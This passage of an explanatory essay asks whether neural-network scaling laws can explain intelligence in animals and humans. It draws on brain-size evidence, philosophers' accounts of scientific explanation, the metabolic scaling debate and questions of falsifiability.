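| List of skills with frequencies k^−1.34 | 0.34 | 13% | 31% |
| Data surface with 8 dimensions | 0.5 | 18% | 42% |
| Superposition | 1 | 33% | 67% |

The superposition figures assume that all the extra neurons add width. The figures would be smaller if some of the neurons instead formed new areas that work one after another.

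### Predictions for animals

If the surface theory applies to brains, the number of neurons should matter most for tasks whose inputs vary in only a few ways. Tripling the neurons would cut the error by about 89% on a task with two dimensions but by only 42% on one with eight. Researchers could train several primate species to judge shapes that differ in two, four or eight features, and compare how quickly errors fall as neuron number rises. These experiments would at least measure error in natural units. But on the simplest tasks, an animal's eyesight might limit its accuracy before its brain did.

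The skill theory predicts that a species with a larger brain will have nearly all the skills of a similar species with a smaller one, plus some rarer skills. It also predicts that each skill will appear fairly abruptly as brains get larger. Existing results fit the first prediction poorly, since chimpanzees are much better than two-year-old children at using a stick to reach a reward. But those children's brains are still developing, and the two species don't need the same skills equally often. A fair test would have to record how often each animal needs a skill in daily life and decide what counts as one skill, and both are difficult.

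Experience should also limit the benefit of size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the skill theory to argue that rereading the same text adds no new rare skills, so the value of a larger network depends on how much new text it is trained on. An animal with a large brain and a monotonous life should likewise gain little from its extra neurons. Researchers could test this by comparing large-brained and small-brained species raised in both varied and monotonous surroundings. The skill theory predicts a wider gap in ability between the species in the varied surroundings.

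Superposition predicts that larger brains confuse similar concepts less, especially when an animal has to use several at once. Behavioural tests could measure this by adding items to a memory task one at a time. It is much harder to measure how much the patterns of brain activity for different concepts overlap. If researchers record 1,000 neurons, even unrelated patterns will have a squared overlap of about 1/1,000 by chance. This would hide any smaller overlap in the whole brain, so researchers could not detect the difference between a monkey and a human.

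If size makes good solutions easier to find, larger-brained animals should need fewer trials to learn an unfamiliar rule, even one that smaller-brained animals eventually master. Counting those trials for each species is the simplest experiment, and the result would also help to choose between theories. In Michaud and colleagues' model, extra parameters only add room for more skills, though they acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice. Sharma and Kaplan likewise say that their theory needs something more to explain why larger networks learn from fewer examples. In the trial counts that Cantlon and Piantadosi collected, humans needed far fewer trials than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees needed fewer than monkeys, as the idea predicts. Language and upbringing may have helped the human children, so a cleaner comparison would be among apes and monkeys raised and trained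 in the same way.

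## Whether a scaling law can explain a particular intelligence

If researchers ran that experiment and found that larger-brained monkeys and apes learn new rules in fewer trials, the result would help explain why large brains are generally more capable than small ones. It still wouldn't explain why humans have grammar and elephants don't, or why chimpanzees remember places better than bonobos, whose brains are nearly as large.

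Branwen, who supports the scaling view, concedes much of this. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen regards intelligence as largely solved, since it is enough compute applied to a search over programs, but adds that this view is "too general to explain" many specific problems. For example, even tiny language models predict the next word of a text better than people do, yet people are far better at practical tasks. A dragonfly can home in on its prey using about 16 neurons, so it is unclear why other abilities need billions. Deep learning has also produced good predictive models of brains, but Branwen thinks neuroscientists have learned nothing important from it about why the g factor is so general.

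A scaling law predicts one number, such as loss, from a few others, such as size and amount of data, so it can explain at most why that number is higher in one system than in another. Two animals might have equal overall ability, one because it remembers places well and the other because it uses tools well, and a law about overall ability would not distinguish them.

This matters less for neural networks, because the training data determine which abilities a network has at a given loss. Lourie and colleagues note that this holds even for networks of different designs. But animals of different species learn from different data, so even if someone could measure an animal's loss, they couldn't tell from it which abilities the animal had.

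### Why this and not that

An explanation is an answer to a why-question, as van Fraassen argued in *Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980). Many why-questions contain a comparison, and changing the comparison changes the answer. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India, for which a farmer and an official of the World Health Organization name different causes, both correctly. The farmer blames the drought because he is comparing this year with other years. The official blames the government for not storing food because she is comparing India with other countries that had a drought but no famine.

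Lipton's rule is that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other. For example, a sprinter's steroid use explains why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat one who took the same drug.

Brain size can be a good answer to one question about intelligence and no answer to another that sounds much like it.

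| Question | Difference in brain size | Could size be the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Why do chimpanzees solve more problems than lemurs? | Very large | Yes |
| Why do humans have grammar and chimpanzees not? | Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons | Yes, along with other differences |
| Why do humans have grammar and elephants not? | Elephants have heavier brains but a third as many cortical neurons | Only if cortical neurons are what matters |
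| Why do humans have grammar and pilot whales not? | Pilot whales seem to have more cortical neurons | No |
| Why do chimpanzees remember places better than bonobos? | Small | Probably not |
| Why did people invent writing 5,000 years ago and not 50,000? | None | No |

*Understanding the human brain*, by DeCasien, Barton and Higham, points to diet as an explanation for the difference between chimpanzees and bonobos. Chimpanzees depend more on food that grows in scattered patches, so they have more reason to remember where it is.

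Brain size may still be part of the reason humans have grammar and macaques don't, despite the example of the pilot whale. Another of Lipton's examples is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only a minority of them. Syphilis still explains why Smith has paresis and Jones, who never had syphilis, does not. A large cortex might likewise be necessary for grammar but not sufficient. Pilot whales would then be like people who have syphilis but never develop paresis. They would be evidence against the claim that a large cortex is enough, and researchers would still have to find out what humans have that whales lack.

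Lipton does not say what to do when two cases differ in several ways, as species nearly always do. If researchers cannot vary those differences separately, size is only one of several possible explanations.

### Deducing a case from a law

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deducing it from a law and the facts of the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, he took laws to be regularities that meet certain further conditions. A network scaling law easily meets this standard, since we can deduce a network's loss from the Hoffmann formula, the network's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

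It is harder to deduce a particular ability from a scaling law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas can cover all the ways performance on different tasks changes with scale. The team instead trained a network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. The network's forecasts are more accurate, but by Hempel's standard they explain less than the formula does, because they don't come from a law that anyone could write down.

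We can't make this deduction for animals, because nobody has a formula for calculating an animal's abilities from its brain. Biologists have laws relating one measure of the brain to another, but an old objection to Hempel's account applies to them. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, we can use the primate rule to calculate brain mass from the number of neurons, or the reverse. To know which explains the other, we need to know how brains grow.

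### Changing the size

James Woodward's account of explanation avoids the flagpole problem. On his view, one thing explains another if changing the first, without disturbing anything else that matters, would change the second. Lengthening the pole would lengthen the shadow, but covering the shadow wouldn't change the pole. The relationship has to hold over some range of changes, so that we can work out what would have happened if things had been different, but it doesn't have to be a universal law.

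Machine-learning teams make such a change whenever they enlarge a network and train it on the same text, so on Woodward's account, a network's size explains its loss.

Evidence of this kind also exists for brains, but it covers much smaller changes. One example is the experiment on mice with the human gene *ARHGAP11B*, though the gene might affect memory in ways other than enlarging the cortex. Sibling comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of brain size, and they suggest it is small. It could explain part of a small difference between two people, but not grammar, since everyone in those studies had it.

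The effect of a larger brain also depends on where the extra tissue goes. Brains grow when particular systems within them grow, and DeCasien and colleagues report that the sizes of two visual structures account for about 35 to 45% of the variation in relative brain size across primates. A monkey with a third more visual cortex and a monkey with a third more of everything else would both have larger brains, but we should expect them to be good at different things. Relative brain size is even harder to interpret because it also depends on body size. Marmosets and their relatives have large brains for their bodies because their bodies shrank faster than their brains did, while humans do because their brains grew faster than their bodies.

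### What happens in between

Someone can meet Woodward's standard without knowing why a change works. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, sets a stricter standard. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes his distinction between phenomenal and explanatory models. A phenomenal model describes inputs and outputs. An explanatory model also identifies the parts that produce the output, what they do and how they fit together. In 2011 Craver and David Kaplan proposed that a model explains only to the extent that its components correspond to those of the real mechanism.

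By this standard, a scaling law is something to be explained, because it includes the number of parameters but not what they do. The theories about data surfaces, skills and superposition are attempts to explain what the parameters do in neural networks.

For brains, researchers would have to find the steps that lead from extra neurons to a particular ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* says that looking for a mechanism often means looking for such intermediate steps. The capacity account offers a possible sequence for grammar, though nobody has traced it in a brain: more neurons let a child hold more items in mind, which lets the child notice how whole phrases relate, and that makes nested sentences learnable.

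Craver and Kaplan's requirement may be too strict, because a useful model in computational neuroscience often has parts that don't match particular neurons or regions. Relaxing the requirement would help a theory such as superposition, which describes patterns of activity across many units. But researchers would still have to show that those patterns exist in brains and change with brain size.

### When the details don't matter

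Some explanations leave out the mechanism. Near a certain temperature and pressure, fluids made of quite different molecules behave the same way, and physicists can predict that behaviour from a crude model of particles on a grid. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that the model explains the behaviour because physicists can show that the details that vary between fluids do not affect it, not because the model resembles real fluids. A biological example is R. A. Fisher's argument that natural selection pushes many species towards equal numbers of males and females. If one sex becomes rare, its members have more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of that sex gain an advantage. This holds however a species determines sex.

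This account of explanation fits Branwen's view best. If intelligence comes from enlarging almost any general learning system, the details of neurons and layers should not matter, and a theory would be better without them.

Liu and Gore attempt an explanation of this kind for language models, and borrow the physicists' term "universality class" for systems with the same exponents. They also show why a network's shape hardly matters. With the number of parameters fixed, a wider network has fewer layers. Widening it reduces one source of error and increases another, and near the best shape the two changes almost cancel. Liu and Gore put the best ratio of width to depth at about 64, and calculate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds only a few percent to the removable loss. This could explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape made so little difference.

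Nobody has proved that nearly all the details of brains are unimportant to their intelligence. Crows are intelligent without a layered cortex, which suggests that layers aren't essential, but layering is only one detail. Some critics of Batterman and Rice also reject their starting point. They hold that a simple model explains a real system because the two share the relevant features, whether or not anyone has proved the other features irrelevant. If they are right, supporters of scaling have to identify the relevant features that brains and networks share.

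Even a complete explanation of this kind would not tell us why humans have grammar and elephants do not, because it would account only for what all large learning systems share. A detail that has no effect on average performance can still determine whether a system has a particular ability. Liu and Gore allow for such differences in the coefficients, which they argue researchers should now study.

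### Metabolism as a precedent

Biologists have had a similar debate about how much energy animals use. In the 1930s, Max Kleiber found that a mammal's resting energy use rises roughly as its body mass to the power 3/4. An older theory predicted an exponent of 2/3, on the grounds that animals use energy in proportion to the surface through which they lose heat. In 1997, Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from the geometry of blood vessels.

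1. Capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, are about the same size in every mammal. An animal's energy use is therefore proportional to the number of its capillaries, n.
2. Evolution has kept the effort of pumping blood low. This requires the total cross-section of the vessels to stay the same at each branching, so it is proportional to n throughout the network.
3. The vessels have to reach every part of a three-dimensional body, so the distance from the heart to a capillary grows as n^(1/3).
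4. The volume of blood is cross-section times distance, or n^(4/3). Blood makes up a constant share of body mass M, so M is proportional to n^(4/3), and n, along with energy use, is proportional to M^(3/4).

An elephant 200,000 times as heavy as a mouse should therefore use only about 9,500 times as much energy, or a twenty-first as much per gram. The theory provides a law, a mechanism and a reason why most differences between mammals don't matter, and no theory of brain size and intelligence provides all three.

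It also turned out to be at least partly wrong. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour adjusted for body temperature, left out animals whose digestion made resting measurements unreliable, and got an exponent close to 2/3. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones, Van Savage and colleagues showed that the relationship between mass and energy use in mammals curves on logarithmic axes. It is steeper among large mammals than small ones, which is why teams with different samples had obtained different exponents. For animals of realistic size, the original theory predicts a slight curve in the opposite direction, so the team had to change the theory's assumptions about blood flow to match the data. Also in 2010, John DeLong and colleagues reported that energy use rises faster than mass in bacteria and roughly in proportion to mass in larger single-celled organisms, so the 3/4 exponent doesn't hold for all life.

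These corrections were possible because West, Brown and Enquist had derived their exponent from stated assumptions. When the data didn't match it, biologists could ask which assumption had failed. The scaling view of intelligence doesn't predict an exponent for animals, so no measurement could count against it in the same way.

The metabolic law was also useful for studying particular species, though it didn't explain them. A sloth uses roughly half the energy expected for its mass. Knowing that sloths are unusual, biologists can look for reasons in their diet of leaves and their slow way of life. For brain mass, allometry similarly shows how far humans are from other primates. But nobody can yet predict how intelligent an animal with a given brain should be, so we can't tell which animals are exceptions.

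### Could the view fail?

Supporters of scaling have an explanation for every species that doesn't fit: crows have tightly packed neurons, elephants have a huge cerebellum, pilot whales have short and uneventful childhoods, and rodents have a separate exponent. Each explanation may be true, but no observation could refute a theory that gives every exception its own exponent or constant. A power law has two constants, so one can be fitted exactly to almost any two species.

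A similar case in physics is self-organised criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles settle into a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. Its supporters hoped it would explain everything from the growth of the universe to economics and literature. According to *Universality* (2021), they used the principle that details don't matter both to justify their simple models and to excuse the ones that didn't fit.

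Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if observations could show it to be false (*Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, 2019). Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, 2024) apply this test to AI's scaling hypothesis, which they split differently from Branwen. Their weak version is that loss follows a power law in compute. It would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew, but they consider it uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. Their strong version is that new abilities appear unpredictably as loss falls. No result could contradict it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

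Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that an ability may seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score it. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^5, so as p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers jumps from 3% to 59%. They recommend using several kinds of score and registering predictions in advance.

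Forecasting has improved since they wrote. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* made useful forecasts for tasks and types of model that were not in its training data. But it needs a model's earlier scores on a task, so it is better suited to predicting how an ability will grow than to identifying abilities that nobody has thought to test. Forecasting is harder for animals, because researchers cannot produce slightly larger versions of an animal and test how their abilities change.

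Supporters of scaling have two good replies. One is that Popper's test is too simple. An article in Scientific American argues that falsification can't work even in principle, because an experimental result is never a fact taken directly from nature. When a result conflicts with a theory, scientists often keep the theory and question something else. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law predicted, astronomers kept the law and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and a new theory of gravity turned out to be the correct explanation.

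Independent evidence supports the explanations for some of the animal exceptions. The neuron counts for crows and parrots didn't depend on how clever anyone thought the birds were. The explanation for pilot whales has less support because it depends on how much a young whale has to learn from, which nobody has measured. The elephant is an intermediate case. It does have few cortical neurons for such a large brain, but ignoring the many more in its cerebellum needs a justification that doesn't come from elephants.

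Separate rules for separate groups can also be legitimate. Smaers and colleagues fitted 30 lines to 1,418 mammal species with at most 47 constants, so the lines could easily have failed to fit. A special constant for a single species can't fail this way, because it can be chosen to match that species.

The other reply is that a general answer suits a general question. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg an inch wide won't go through a round hole an inch across. The geometry explains this better than a list of the positions of all the peg's atoms, because it applies equally to wood and steel. If someone asks why larger networks of many designs all predict text better, an answer that ignores the designs is the right kind of answer. Branwen's phrase "too general" is a criticism only when the question is about one animal or one ability.

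Supporters of the view could therefore make it testable by stating it more precisely. They could choose a measure of size, a measure of learning time and a set of tasks, fit one rule to half of the species in each large group, and publish predictions for the other half. A rule would fail if it predicted no better than body mass does. Herculano-Houzel did something similar when she published her predictions for an elephant's brain five years before her group counted its neurons. Nobody has made comparable predictions about intelligence.

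### A law or a history

A fixed rule might still tell us little about humans, who are a single species with an unusual past. In *Human Brain Evolution*, the anthropologist Dietrich Stout asks whether to explain that past with a law or a history. He focuses on the social brain hypothesis, the idea that primates evolved large brains to cope with life in large groups. Robin Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain live in larger groups. He extended the trend line for apes to humans and got a natural group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number. Dunbar and others also used the line to estimate group sizes for extinct hominins, then used those estimates to date the origin of language.

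The ape line was based on only three species. Stout repeated the calculation with five and found no clear relationship. The new line predicted human groups of 62. Gibbons and gorillas are each unusual enough to justify leaving them out, and leaving out one or the other changed the prediction to 87 in one case and 9,913 in the other. Extending any line from apes to human intelligence has the same problem, because there are so few living ape species and humans fall so far outside their range.

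Stout contrasts two views of what evolutionary explanation requires. Matt Cartmill argues that a scientific explanation needs a general law of the form "if A, then B", and that without recurring patterns, students of human evolution are only telling stories. He accepts that unique events therefore have no scientific explanation, and doubts that we will ever know why our ancestors began to walk upright. Stephen Jay Gould thought that unique events can be explained as well as any others once they have happened, if enough evidence survives to reconstruct the sequence that led to them.

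Stout argues that the two are closer than they appear, because a history also depends on general causes. Newton's laws apply to a falling leaf as much as to Neptune, but to explain where the leaf landed we also need to know about every gust of wind. He suggests that brain evolution is more like the leaf. The general law would be that larger brains are useful to nearly any animal, other things being equal. Animals differ in whether they can support one, depending on their food, their risk of dying young and the help their parents can give.

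If a larger brain would benefit almost any mammal, its usefulness can't explain why humans got one and other apes did not. The explanation has to be what allowed humans to support one. Stout discusses a proposal that hominins began to hunt together about 2.5 million years ago. Better food and sharing would have lowered the death rate and supported slower childhoods, which would have allowed larger brains, better tools and still better food. Stout warns that the evidence for such early hunting is thin, amounting to a few cut marks on the bones of large animals, and that we may never identify the event that started the cycle.

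DeCasien and colleagues also doubt that social life was the main cause. In newer analyses with many more species, diet and range predict relative brain size in primates better than group size does. They don't dismiss social life, since hominins had to learn toolmaking and cooking from one another, but they think it may have changed particular brain systems without necessarily enlarging the whole brain.

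This kind of history can also be tested. If brains had begun to grow long before diets improved, better food couldn't have started the process. Archaeologists can look for the order of events in butchered bones, worn teeth and stone tools, and estimate from fossil teeth how quickly children grew up. Grammar leaves no such remains, so why humans have it and elephants don't may be the hardest of these questions to answer by either method.
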